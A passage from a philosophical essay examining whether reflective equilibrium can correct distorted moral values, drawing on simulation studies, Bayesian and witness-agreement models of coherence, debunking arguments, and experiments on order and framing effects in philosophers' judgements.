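If the method requires particular weights, someone has to find out which. One suggestion is to look for weights that give the most plausible results and make the method behave as its supporters expect. This is sensible if the expected behaviour is, say, that contradictions disappear. It is less helpful with Oskar. If we choose the weights because they lead him to the egalitarian theory, we must already know that this theory is better, so his arriving at it gives us no further reason to believe it.

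In *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel tested the complaint that bad starting points lead to bad results ("garbage in – garbage out"). He ran the model 11,250 times, using 225 sets of arguments, 25 starting points for each and two choices of weights. He compared the results with those of two simple procedures. One finds the smallest set of principles behind the starting commitments and accepts whatever follows from them. The other leaves the commitments alone if they are consistent and otherwise drops one at random.

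In some conditions the model was worse than the lazy procedures at moving away from the starting point and removing inconsistency, and in others it was better. Most of the weightings that did well favoured account and systematicity. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium is not too conservative, provided people give these virtues enough weight.

His results answer the charge that the method can only rearrange what a person already thinks, but they have less to do with distorted values. The sentences in such simulations have no content, so "garbage" can only mean something like inconsistency, and a consistent racist's views would not count as garbage. How far someone's views move is also a poor sign of improvement, because a large move is good only if they began in the wrong place, and Greta moved further than she should have.

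The dissertation contains a case much like Oskar's. From a single starting point, Freivogel found two full equilibria, the strongest kind the model allows, each stable over a range of weights. The typical weights for the first were 0.26 for account, 0.62 for systematicity and 0.12 for faithfulness. In the second, where they were 0.43, 0.13 and 0.44, the person ended with two principles instead of one but stayed closer to her initial beliefs.

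A defender of reflective equilibrium might use one finding against Oskar. Freivogel tried 276 choices of weights on each of 100 random starting points. On average, 67% of the best-scoring endpoints were full equilibria when account had more weight than faithfulness, compared with 9% when it did not. Someone who cares mainly about protecting her original judgements will therefore seldom reach full equilibrium. The weights that kept Oskar exclusionary also favoured faithfulness, at 0.4 against 0.3 for account.

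But Oskar can easily cross it. With weights of 0.5 for account, 0.2 for systematicity and 0.3 for faithfulness, the exclusionary theory still scores higher, 0.83 to 0.77, even though account has the largest weight.

The exact percentages don't support strong conclusions. Freivogel and Cacean compared the original model with three variants over a wide range of settings and found that the behaviour of all four depended crucially on details such as the weights and the number of sentences. They declined to draw any general conclusion about how well the models perform.

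### Whether there is only one equilibrium

Rawls left open whether a final equilibrium exists and whether it is unique. In the model's simple world, a stopping point always exists, but there may be more than one, even for one person with one set of weights.

Suppose that someone choosing between P and Q starts by accepting judgements 3 to 7. These judgements are consistent, but P rules out 6 and Q rules out 4, so she cannot keep them all under either principle. The two principles are equally good from her starting point, so she has to choose at random. She ends up either accepting P and judgement 4 or accepting Q and *denying* judgement 4. If judgement 4 were that slavery is wrong, her view of slavery would depend on that random choice.

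On her way to Q she also loses judgement 3, although Q does not contradict it. She first keeps 3 as an extra principle alongside Q. She then drops the principle because her theory is tidier without it, and finally drops the judgement because her theory no longer explains it. A person can thus lose a conviction merely because nothing else in their theory supports it. Knight could lose his belief that no fellow citizen should starve in this way, if the rest of his theory did not imply it.

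A further problem is that people who start with different views may not end up agreeing. Freivogel also tested this by simulation. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences and gave each set two random starting points, for a total of 26,000 runs. The weights were 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. About half of the runs reached a full equilibrium, and about three quarters of those could reach only one such equilibrium. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, but the two equilibria were the same in only 648 of those pairs, or roughly a quarter.

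Complete agreement is a demanding standard for two random starting points, and he found partial agreement more often. Among the pairs in which both runs reached equilibrium, only 7% began with commitments that could all be true together, but 31% ended with such commitments. He thinks this is because systematicity rules out most theories, leaving people fewer to disagree about.

He then took 30 sets of arguments and tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each set. Typically, about 870 of these led to a full equilibrium, and they ended in only 22 different sets of commitments. So there are not as many equilibria as there are people.

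For distorted values, however, the content of the equilibria matters more than their number. In each of the 30 sets, for each of the seven sentences, some starting point led to an equilibrium that included the sentence and another led to one that included its negation. Freivogel doesn't regard this as a serious problem, because people who discover that their results are very different should become suspicious and reflect further. The people in his simulations never meet, so it remains an open question whether they would then agree.

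Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled a whole community. They guaranteed that each member would reach an equilibrium and put many constraints on how members deliberate, but still found it "surprisingly difficult" to get the community to converge on a small number of equilibria. This is less encouraging than Freivogel's 22, but a list of seven sentences leaves people little room to differ. A person can accept, reject or ignore each sentence, so there are a little over two thousand possible outlooks. With a hundred sentences there would be more than 10⁴⁷.

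Rawls allowed in a 1974 lecture that people might still hold contrary moral conceptions even if everyone had reached wide equilibrium. This possibility limits what an equilibrium can validate. If moral realism is correct, two incompatible equilibria cannot both be true, though it may still be reasonable for each person to hold the view she has reached. Proposals to give an AI the values people would converge on after reflection also face a difficulty if people would not converge.

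Convergence would not validate Oskar's views either. If everyone in his country starts with his seven judgements and uses his weights, they will all end up agreeing, and the minority will be no better off.

### Comparison with Bayesian reasoners

Kelly and McGrath grant, for the sake of argument, that each person can reach only one equilibrium. But they doubt that different people would reach the same one, and they compare people to Bayesian reasoners whose starting probabilities are too far apart for them ever to agree.

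A Bayesian reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability, called her prior, before she sees the evidence, and then revises it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. As evidence accumulates, differences between priors often stop mattering. Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads three times in four. Ann thinks the two are equally likely, while Ben gives the bias a probability of 1%. The coin then lands heads 20 times in a row. Each head is one and a half times as likely if the coin is biased as if it is fair, so Ann is now more than 99.9% sure of the bias and Ben is 97% sure.

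This does not always happen. If Clara gave the bias a probability of zero, she will still give it zero after a million heads, because the rule multiplies her prior and zero times anything is zero. For any number of tosses, there is also a prior above zero that is low enough to leave a person unconvinced at the end. Clara has followed the rule at every step, and the rule does not exclude a prior like hers.

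Like Clara, Oskar can follow his method without a mistake and never come to agree with decent people. In one respect he is worse off than Ben. Ben's coin lands heads whatever he expects, and Ann sees the same heads, so more tosses would convince him. But much of Oskar's moral evidence consists of his own judgements. If we show him 20 new cases of employers who refuse to pay members of the minority, he will probably judge that the employers did nothing wrong, and those 20 new judgements in favour of the exclusionary theory will entrench him further.

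Stating reflective equilibrium in terms of probability makes little difference. In one such version, a person accepts whatever follows from the comprehensive theory that is most probable given her own degrees of belief. This explains why she should prefer one theory to another, but what counts as probable still depends on her original degrees of belief.

The comparison assumes that Oskar's reactions to new cases will always match his old ones, but people sometimes react in ways they didn't expect. A man who has always thought that the minority feel less than he does may see one of their funerals and find that he can no longer believe it.

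### Loyalty to the start, and conversion

How much such an experience may change a person's views depends on how faithful she must stay to the ones she started with. The model always measures faithfulness by comparing her current commitments with her original ones. Her original judgements, including those she now thinks were foolish, therefore still count however many times she has revised her views.

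Beisbart and colleagues give two reasons for this arrangement, both from the work of the epistemologist Catherine Elgin. One is that the initial commitments have some credibility, which helps justify the final result. For Elgin, we have to start from what we already accept, and our final system has to be reasonable in light of it. She thinks any initial commitment can be revised, but a person needs a reason to abandon one.

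The other reason is that someone who moves too far from her initial commitments may change the subject, as I would if I set out to explain what makes a distribution of wealth just and ended with a theory of what makes it efficient. This reason has little force in Oskar's case, because he could reverse all seven of his exclusionary judgements and still be answering his original question of how people may treat the minority.

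Michael DePaul, a moral philosopher who has defended a version of reflective equilibrium, allows for a more radical change. He thinks a person may undergo something like a conversion, in which she adopts a moral outlook that her earlier beliefs did not support, and that this need not be irrational.

Suppose Oskar breaks his leg in the mountains and spends a winter with a family from the minority. By spring he can no longer think of them as people whose land may simply be taken. He thinks he was blind before, not that he has sacrificed seven judgements to save three. Nor did he change his mind by discovering that the egalitarian theory is more systematic. If he had calculated in the autumn which theory he should hold, he might have got the exclusionary one. On Elgin's view, he still owes some account of why his old commitments should give way to the new ones, whereas on DePaul's he may simply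 begin again from what he now sees. In the model, beginning again would mean replacing C₀, which the rules do not permit.

DePaul's view seems closer to how people escape from distorted values, and it offers Oskar a way out that no choice of weights could guarantee. But people also convert to distorted values. A kind, lonely student might join a political movement and, after a winter with its members, no longer be able to think of immigrants as people who matter, while believing that he was blind before.

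DePaul saw this danger and asked how a person can tell experiences that educate her moral judgement from those that corrupt it. One answer is that Oskar's winter showed him what the family was really like, whereas the student's friends lied to him about immigrants. This is a good answer when an experience corrupts someone by giving him false beliefs. If the student's friends told him nothing false and merely taught him not to care, we can still say that he has become worse, but we are relying on our own moral judgements, which he no longer shares.

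## Why agreement among beliefs is evidence only if they have some credibility already

In 1979 Richard Brandt objected that a person's confidence in a moral belief does not show how credible the belief is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reflective equilibrium quotes his complaint that nobody had given a reason to think that "initial credence levels, for a person, correspond to credibilities". Oskar is sure that settlers may take the minority's land, but his confidence does not make that belief credible. His seven exclusionary judgements may fit together as well as the chapters of a novel and still be false.

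Cloos (2009), in *The evidential weight of considered moral judgments*, calls this the "input objection" and complains that defenders of the method have mostly avoided it. Norman Daniels, for example, admitted that satisfactory credentials for considered judgements would be good to have, but he described how a person could test and revise the judgements instead of supplying those credentials. Scanlon concedes that the method's force depends on the credibility of its starting points.

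His concession leaves open how much credibility the beliefs need, and whether enough agreement could make up for having none. Philosophers have worked out fairly exact answers by thinking about agreement among witnesses.

### Witnesses who tell the same story

The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that if several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, we have good reason to believe it, even if we would not have believed any of them alone. They could have told so many different false stories that it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had all told the same one. But Lewis thought agreement gave us this reason only if each report had some credibility to begin with. He was mainly interested in memory, and held that if remembering something gave us no reason at all to think it had happened, agreement among memories would not help.

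Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that Lewis's example proved him wrong. He argued that as long as the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only explanation, even if we know them all to be habitual liars.

Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, describes a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. Each witness is as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller, and a liar picks one of the nine innocent people at random. A witness will therefore name Smith half the time if he is guilty, but only one time in 18 if he is innocent. Because a report against Smith is nine times as likely if he is guilty, it raises the probability of his guilt from 10% to 50%. A second report raises it to 90%.

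BonJour seems to be right about habitual liars too, because even their reports are each worth something. If each witness lies four times in five, five reports against Smith still raise the probability of his guilt from 10% to more than 86%. These witnesses name the culprit 20% of the time, while blind guessing would be right only 10% of the time. If the witnesses were also right only 10% of the time, each would be as likely to name Smith if he was innocent as if he was guilty, and 20 reports against him would leave the probability at 10%.

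Michael Huemer in 1997 and Erik Olsson in 2002 proved the general point. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sketches the proof for two witnesses. Let A be a claim, and let E₁ and E₂ be two reports that A is true. If E₁ alone leaves the probability of A unchanged, E₁ must be just as likely when A is false as when A is true. The same holds for E₂. If the reports are also independent, meaning that once we know whether A is true neither report tells us anything more about the other, we can multiply their probabilities:

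P(E₁, E₂ | A) = P(E₁ | A) × P(E₂ | A) = P(E₁ | not A) × P(E₂ | not A) = P(E₁, E₂ | not A)

Both reports together are therefore as likely when A is false as when it is true, and they leave its probability where it was.

Roche thinks BonJour may not have meant to deny this. On his reading, BonJour claimed only that agreement can help even when each report leaves a claim no more likely to be true than false, as with the habitual liars, and Lewis could have accepted that.

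### Five moral judgements

Many moral questions, such as whether a practice is permissible, have only two answers. Suppose a moral claim has a probability of 0.5, and a person makes five judgements that support it. The table shows how probable the claim becomes, depending on how likely she was to make each judgement if the claim was true and if it was false.

| Her judgements | Chance of each if the claim is true | Chance of each if it is false | Probability of the claim afterwards |
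| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent, slightly reliable | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.88 |
| Independent, unconnected with the truth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Independent, slightly worse than chance | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| All echo one slightly reliable source | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

In the first case, each judgement is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so five of them raise the odds that it is true from even to about 7.6 to 1. Anna's views about lying to buyers, friends and killers could support one another in this way even if she is no moral expert, as long as she is right about such things slightly more often than chance.

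The second case applies to someone who would have made the same judgements whatever the truth was. If Oskar's parents and teachers would have told him that the minority have no claim to their land whether or not this was true, his belief is no evidence about their claim. A very effective upbringing might make both chances 0.95 instead of 0.5, and his judgements would be just as worthless as evidence, although he would hold them with great confidence.

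Self-interest can produce judgements of the third kind, which are worse than worthless as evidence. Suppose the owners of an estate are most inclined to call an arrangement fair when it lets them take what belongs to their tenants. They will approve of unfair arrangements more often than fair ones. One judgement that an arrangement is fair lowers the probability that it is fair from 0.5 to 0.4, and five such judgements lower it to 0.12. An outsider who knew about this tendency would do better to believe the opposite of what the owners say.

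In the fourth case, five neighbours repeat what they heard from the same preacher. The first report raises the claim's probability to 0.6, and the other four add nothing because they come from the same source. The same thing can happen within one person. Oskar regards his views on land, wages and so on as seven separate convictions. If he derived them all from a single lesson, that "these people are not like us", they give him at most one piece of evidence, which is no more credible than the lesson.

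Reflective equilibrium can itself make judgements less independent. A detective who persuaded witnesses to change their statements until they matched could not cite the match as evidence. Someone who gives up a judgement because it conflicts with her principles is doing something similar, so she has partly produced the agreement among her final beliefs. Rewarding a language model for giving consistent answers raises the same problem. Elgin warns that mutual support may come from "a judicious disregard for contravening considerations". To estimate how much evidence a person has, we should count all the judgements she started with, including those she later dropped.

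### Whether beliefs are like witnesses

One person's beliefs all depend on the same memory, education and temperament, unlike the reports of separate witnesses in court. Defenders of coherentism can use this difference to resist the proof. Suppose the witnesses against Smith belong to one family. There is a 10% chance that they are all truthful and a 90% chance that they are all liars who each pick an innocent person at random without consulting each other. One report against Smith leaves the probability that he is guilty at 10%. But two reports raise it to 50% and three raise it to 90%, because a family of liars would rarely agree by accident.

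Each report alone is no evidence, but together they are strong evidence. This doesn't contradict the proof, which assumes that the reports are independent once we know whether Smith is guilty. The family's reports are not, since if one member is honest, the others are too. Huemer came to think that his 1997 refutation of coherentism was mistaken. *Weak bayesian coherentism* (Huemer 2007) derives a general condition under which agreement between two sources with no credibility of their own can make what they report more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coherentism objects to his later redefinition of independence, because the standard definition has proved so useful elsewhere. Still, the family may be a better model of one person's beliefs than independent reports are.

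It still does little for people with distorted values. The agreement is evidence of Smith's guilt only because the liars would scatter their accusations over nine people. If the family hated Smith and always named him when they lied, the probability of his guilt would be about 11% after one report and still about 11% after a hundred. Prejudice and self-interest push people's errors all the same way, unlike carelessness, which tends to scatter them. An upbringing that taught Oskar to despise the minority would have affected his views on their land, wages and marriages, and these views would fit together because they were distorted.

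If a question has only one wrong answer, everyone who gets it wrong gives the same answer. Roche suggests that we test coherence by assuming we know nothing about a person's reliability, and so treating her as equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. With ten suspects, this assumption was enough to make each report credible. But if the question is whether a practice is permissible, and an unreliable person always gets it wrong, her judgement leaves the probability of the claim at 0.5. Learning that her other judgements agree with it does not help if they are all reliable or all unreliable together, because a thorough moral education would make them agree whether it was good or bad.

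Roche also distinguishes a belief's being credible from the believer's having a reason for it. In an example adapted from BonJour, Norman believes that the president is in New York. The belief comes from a reliable power of clairvoyance, but Norman doesn't know he has this power, and none of his other beliefs support it. Coherentists say that Norman's belief is unjustified, but they can agree that his having it makes it more likely that the president is in New York. Knight's conviction that no fellow citizen should starve, for which he can offer no evidence, could be credible in this way. Martin's belief in random killing may feel the same to him, so neither man can tell from the feeling whether his conviction is credible.

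A more radical objection is that probability is the wrong tool. According to the coherentism entry, Ted Poston argues that BonJour's claim fails only because of the probabilistic framework, and that Paul Thagard's theory, in which beliefs cohere largely by explaining one another, avoids the problem. But Thagard's theory also treats observation reports as acceptable to some degree on their own, so it too relies on initial credibility.

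The model is also difficult to apply to morality, because it relies on comparing how likely a person would be to make a judgement if it were true and if it were false. This comparison makes sense to a moral realist. A constructivist who thinks that a person's coherent outlook determines what is true for that person need not accept it, since on her view agreement does not have to be *evidence* of anything further. She avoids Brandt's objection, but she has to say that random killing really is a duty for Martin if his outlook is coherent enough.

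### More coherent does not mean more likely

Even if someone's judgements are independent and slightly reliable, as in the first row of the table, the more coherent of two outlooks is not always the more probable, everything else being equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved this in 2003. They found two sets of three claims whose order of probability reverses as the sources become more reliable. Whichever set a measure of coherence ranks higher, the other is more likely to be true at some level of reliability. Olsson reached a similar result in 2005 in a different way.

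We therefore cannot defend Greta's simpler theory about disabled people by saying that tidier theories are always more likely to be true. Coherence may still be a useful guide. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, cited in the coherentism entry, higher coherence usually went with higher probability on almost all the established measures. The entry adds that incoherence is often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs. But Angere's finding assumes that the sources are independent and individually credible, and we cannot assume this about a person with distorted values.

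### Astrology, theology and the gambler

Scanlon has compared moral judgements with those of astrologers. An astrologer may be confident that people born under Leo are proud and that certain positions of Mars cause stormy marriages. She can look for principles that explain these judgements, drop any judgements that do not fit, and reach an equilibrium. Her equilibrium gives us no reason to think that Mars affects marriages, because nothing suggests that her judgements ever depended on what Mars does.

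Astrology is an easy case because we can compare horoscopes with divorce records. A defender of reflective equilibrium might say that comparing ethics to astrology is unfair, since ethics makes no such predictions. Kelly and McGrath replied with the harder case of theology, where many claims about the nature of God predict nothing that anyone could check. Two theologians of different faiths could each consider every argument and reach an equilibrium, but someone who thought that neither had any contact with God would not be impressed by how well their beliefs fitted together. If one of them did have such contact, her equilibrium might be worth a great deal. In both theology and ethics, a starting judgement does not become credible just because no evidence contradicts it.

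In 1980 the philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett challenged Goodman's account of how rules and inferences justify each other, using a case in which we know the right answer. The gambler we met earlier gave up her inference that black was due, but Stich and Nisbett argued that many people would not. Such a person might accept, on reflection, the rule that an outcome becomes more likely the longer it has failed to appear, and find that this rule matched his inferences about roulette, dice and the sex of his next child. His rule and his inferences would then be in equilibrium, but neither would be justified.

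One reply is that the gambler's equilibrium is narrow. He would have trouble keeping his rule if he considered probability theory, or asked how the wheel's past spins could affect the next one. He could also test the rule by recording what happens after every run of eight reds. This is a good reply about gambling, but Oskar has no such record to consult on whether he may take his neighbours' land.

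L. Jonathan Cohen replied that experiments on bad reasoning reveal lapses rather than bad rules. Fluent English speakers sometimes produce ungrammatical sentences, and people with a sound underlying sense of probability may likewise make mistakes at the casino. Cohen may be right about the gambler, but Oskar's judgements do not look like lapses, because he makes them consistently and stands by them when he is rested and has time to think.

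Stich and Nisbett themselves proposed using the equilibrium of experts instead of the gambler's. Statisticians would correct him, and he has good reason to defer to them because their predictions come true. Moral experts are harder to identify. If Oskar chooses them, he may well choose the people who taught him to despise the minority, and if we choose them for him, we rely on our own view of who judges well.

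### Every method needs starting points

A defender of reflective equilibrium can answer Brandt that every method starts from something it does not independently prove. Scientists rely on their senses and memory, and any attempt to show that these are reliable will use them again. Brandt's own alternative, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, starts from a person's desires and determines which of them the person would still have after full exposure to facts and logic, but it gives no independent proof that those desires are good.

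This answer works against a critic who rejects the method only because it uses unproved judgements. Demanding proof would also rule out astronomy. The witness model doesn't require proof either. Five agreeing judgements, each with only a 60% chance of being right, raised the probability of a claim from 0.5 to 0.88, and 20 would raise it above 0.999. If ordinary moral judgement is even slightly reliable, and people's errors are reasonably independent, careful reflection could achieve a lot.

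But the answer does not show that any particular starting points are credible. We have to trust some judgements, but that is no reason to trust Oskar's, just as courts' need to rely on witnesses is no reason to believe the family that hates Smith. Sight and memory also have support that many moral judgements lack. A man who misremembers where he parked will find an empty space, whether or not his other beliefs would lead him to doubt himself. A moral mistake may have no consequence that would reveal it to the person who makes it. Kelly and McGrath's demand for justified starting judgements at least addresses this problem.

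Defenders of the method sometimes make a more modest claim. According to the entry on reflective equilibrium, the views of someone who has considered few arguments, and whose views are patchy and contradictory, are not typically as credible as those of someone who has reached wide equilibrium. This is plausible for people whose judgements are somewhat reliable. For the estate owners, the reverse may be true. One of their judgements lowered the probability of the claim to 0.4, and five lowered it to 0.12. The more of these judgements an owner builds into a system, the further he is likely to get from the truth, so an owner with a few muddled opinions may be nearer to it.

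The landlord may still be reasonable in relying on his judgements if, like the juror who trusted forged evidence, he has no reason to suspect them. But his tenants need not share his confidence in them. If they know that he approves of whatever enriches him, they have no reason to pay the rent he thinks is fair just because he has reflected for years and found no inconsistency. He could discover this bias himself, without first changing any moral belief, by comparing the arrangements he has called fair with his accounts.

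## Whether background theories can correct distorted values

The landlord's accounts can correct him because their figures do not depend on what he thinks is fair. Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium hope that background theories can correct moral views in general in the same way. Daniels (1996) argues in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* that agreement between judgements and principles is not enough to justify either, because the judgements may only reflect someone's class, culture, self-interest or historical accident.

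A background theory corrects a judgement when it conflicts with the judgement, or the principle behind it, and the person trusts the theory more. Suppose Oskar thinks settlers may take the minority's land because its members have no attachment to particular places. Then he reads an anthropologist's evidence that the same families have farmed one valley for three centuries and grieve when they have to leave it. If he trusts the evidence, he has a reason to give up his principle, even though the principle fits all his judgements about land. DePaul, whom Knight quotes, thinks it would be irrational to keep a moral theory that fits one's moral beliefs after realising it conflicts with non-moral beliefs one finds more compelling.

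### The independence constraint

Daniels requires background theories to have some support of their own. Under this requirement, called the independence constraint, they must support a principle on grounds that are at least partly independent of how well it fits the person's judgements about the matter. Otherwise, a wide equilibrium is no better supported than a narrow one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of what the constraint excludes. Someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and adopts a principle of justice that says so. She then defends the principle with two theories. The first is that nobody should be badly off except through their own genuine choice, and the second is that nobody is responsible for their choices. Together they imply her principle. But if she believes the second theory only because she is convinced that nobody should be very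 badly off, she has counted that conviction twice as support for her principle.

Oskar might do this too. He might say that employers need not pay members of the minority because they hardly mind being poor, and believe that they hardly mind because he can't see anything wrong with not paying them. The constraint removes the extra support he thought he had, but does not change his original judgement about wages.

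D. W. Haslett objects that the constraint is easy to abuse. A person could hold back some of her judgements when choosing her principles, use them later to support her background theories, and then claim that the theories were independent. Knight replies that the constraint forbids this. A judgement that supports her principles counts as support for them whenever she brings it in, so she may not also use it to support her theories.

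This answers Haslett, but Oskar could follow the rule honestly and still go wrong. Suppose he bases his principle on his judgements about land and wages, and his theory of the minority's character on his teacher's claim that they are lazy. He uses no judgement twice. But if the same teacher also taught him the judgements about land and wages, the agreement between the principle and the theory adds little support, as with the neighbours who all listened to one preacher. Daniels's constraint covers which beliefs a person uses to support which others, but not where she got them.

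DePaul thought the constraint unnecessary, since anyone who made up her background beliefs to suit her moral judgements would not be following the method. But people seldom do this on purpose. Daniels worried more that a principle might fit someone's judgements by accident, just as "everyone in this village is left-handed" might be true without being a law of nature. DePaul answered that considering enough cases would expose such accidents. More cases would not help Oskar, who would judge them as he judged the old ones, but an independent theory might at least contradict his judgements.

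### Correcting a factual error

The anthropologist's evidence could change Oskar's mind about the valley only if he already trusted that kind of evidence, based his view on the minority's supposed lack of attachment to the land, and thought that such attachment gives people some claim to it.

People often fail the second condition without realising it. The father who keeps his daughters out of school may learn that study does not damage their health. He will probably let them go if their health was his real concern, but if he mainly wanted them to be obedient, he will soon find another reason to keep them out, such as needing them at home. Knight concedes that people may retain prejudices "in a rationalized form" when they can find plausible explanations for them. One precaution is to ask the father, before he sees the evidence, what he would do if his fear turned out to be groundless.

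Medical research can change what even a sincere father thinks he should do only if he already cares about his daughters' health, because research can show how school affects them but not that their health matters. For the same reason, no factual discovery would obviously correct Martin, who already knows that the people he kills will suffer.

### Exposing an unreliable origin

Another way to challenge a judgement, regardless of its content, is to show that the person holds it for a bad reason. In *Ethics and intuitions* (2005), Peter Singer tries to do this for some of the most widely shared moral judgements.

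He discusses two cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can throw a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the other, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large person off a footbridge into its path. People tend to think pushing is worse, although either act kills one person and saves five. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joshua Greene and colleagues found in 2001 that brain areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered "personal" cases like the footbridge.

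Singer argues that our ancestors faced violence at close quarters for a very long time and evolved a strong emotional response to it, whereas nobody could kill by throwing a switch until a century or two ago. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago, and concludes that we should not give such responses a central role in moral theory. *Fresh Air?* explains that he was criticizing the practice of rejecting a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, because it conflicts with common intuitions.

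To reach this conclusion from the brain scans and the evolutionary history, Singer also needs the claim that the difference between pushing and switching is morally irrelevant, which is itself a moral judgement. Someone who thinks that pushing a man off a bridge uses him as a tool can accept everything Singer says about evolution and reply that evolution gave us a good response in this case. Parents' love for their children presumably has an evolutionary explanation too, and few people value it less for that reason.

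The philosopher Folke Tersman replied that wide reflective equilibrium can accommodate Singer's argument. We could redefine considered judgements to exclude those with a suspect origin, or admit those judgements and then revise them in light of his argument. Knight makes a related point about critics who trace moral beliefs to outdated religion or social conditions. A person seeking equilibrium can use any good evidence these critics have, and without such evidence their criticism fails anyway.

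Tersman and Knight are right that a person can use evidence about the origins of her moral judgements, but to do so she needs some view of which origins are bad. Suppose Oskar learns that all seven of his judgements about the minority go back to a single teacher. If he thinks the teacher was wise, the discovery is no more worrying than learning that his geometry goes back to Euclid.

McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, imagines a man called Hopeless who is most confident in his moral judgements when they are unstable and formed in conditions that encourage bias. Telling Hopeless that he reached a verdict in a rage would give him another reason to believe it. Few people are like Hopeless, but many trust the people who brought them up, and that trust may also keep background theories from correcting the distorted values they were taught.

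*Against Reflective Equilibrium?*, a set of lecture notes that draws on Greene's later work, gives a broader argument of this kind, which does not depend on which differences are morally relevant. It suggests that our starting judgements ultimately come from fast mental processes that give up some accuracy for speed. These processes work well enough in familiar situations but will sometimes go wrong in unfamiliar ones. Someone who builds principles on these judgements may be like the Aristotelian physicists, who made a system out of everyday expectations about how things move. The notes also mention Peter Railton's reply that fast processes need not be unreliable in unfamiliar circumstances. Even if the argument succeeds, it would do little to correct Oskar's judgements about the minority, because they concern people he has lived beside all his life, and so familiar situations.

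### Philosophers who knew about the bias

Some biases are easier to reject than the influence of one's upbringing. Nearly everyone would agree that a moral judgement should not depend on the order of two examples, or on whether the same outcome is described as lives saved or lives lost. The encyclopedia suggests that psychological theories would alert a person to such effects and let her compensate for them.

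*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested whether philosophers, who ought to be good at judging moral cases, are less biased than other academics. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of whom had doctorates, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read two trolley cases in random order and rated the action in each from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). One case was always Switch. The other was either Push, the footbridge case, or Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor and drops a person into the trolley's path.

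The participants then chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease would kill 800 people unless someone acted. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read descriptions of the same programmes that gave the number of people who would die instead of the number who would be saved.

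| What they measured | In one condition | In the other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average badness of Switch | 3.2 if it came first | 4.2 if it came second |
| Share who rated Push and Switch the same | 24% if Switch came first | 45% if Push came first |
| Share who rated Drop and Switch the same | 46% if Switch came first | 70% if Drop came first |
| Philosophers who preferred the gamble | 79% if they read "die" | 32% if they read "saved" |
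| Other academics who preferred the gamble | 83% if they read "die" | 43% if they read "saved" |

Order changed ratings of Switch by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, a fairly large effect for something that ought to make no difference. Order and wording affected philosophers about as much as non-philosophers. The study was large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference between the two groups in how much order affected their ratings.

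Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to think about arguments on both sides, variants of the case and other ways of describing it, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but order and wording influenced their answers just as much.

The effects were no smaller among philosophers who knew the subject, whether they were among the 77% familiar with the trolley problem and a related moral doctrine or the 62% familiar with framing effects, the psychologists' term for the influence of wording. The same was true of the smaller groups who claimed expertise or a stable opinion. When Switch came second, the share who rated the two trolley cases the same rose from 26% to 56% among professors who specialised in ethics, and from 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. The difference between these groups was not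 statistically significant, and comparisons within the philosophers were less reliable because the groups were smaller.

Reflection changed some people's views. Of those who had to reflect, 39% rated their two trolley cases the same, compared with 54% of the rest. But the new views depended on the order of the cases as much as the old ones did. The Daily Nous guest post *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later research has confirmed the order effects among moral philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also mention a 2014 study in which intelligence analysts were more prone to framing effects than college students.

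Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants spent a minute or two on a questionnaire, which involves far less reflection than wide reflective equilibrium requires. None of them saw how they would have answered in the other order, whereas a person seeking equilibrium can compare two descriptions of the same choice and notice that she has answered them differently. So knowing about a bias may not remove it, but routinely rewriting every choice both ways might. David Mandel has also suggested that people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case it could be rational to choose differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explains their results, partly because experts on framing would know the numbers were meant to be exact.

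McPherson uses earlier research on order effects to argue that there may be no fact about what a person would believe in wide equilibrium. If two examples can influence her differently depending on which comes first, then the order in which she meets every reasonable moral argument could lead her to very different views. The evidence for order effects on principles is weaker. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that 62% of philosophers who read the cases in one order accepted that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who read the cases in the other order. In 2015, the figures were 59% and 62%, and the effect had disappeared.

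These philosophers would presumably have been embarrassed to learn that the order of the questions had influenced them, whereas Oskar thinks ancestry should influence him and so isn't embarrassed that it does.

### An argument the person has not heard

A third kind of correction tests a person's reasons for one judgement against his other judgements, without relying on new facts or on where a judgement came from. Someone might ask Oskar why it would be wrong to let one of the minority's children drown. If he says that she would be terrified and would lose the rest of her life, he will have trouble explaining why her parents' terror and lives count for nothing. He may never have considered the two questions together.

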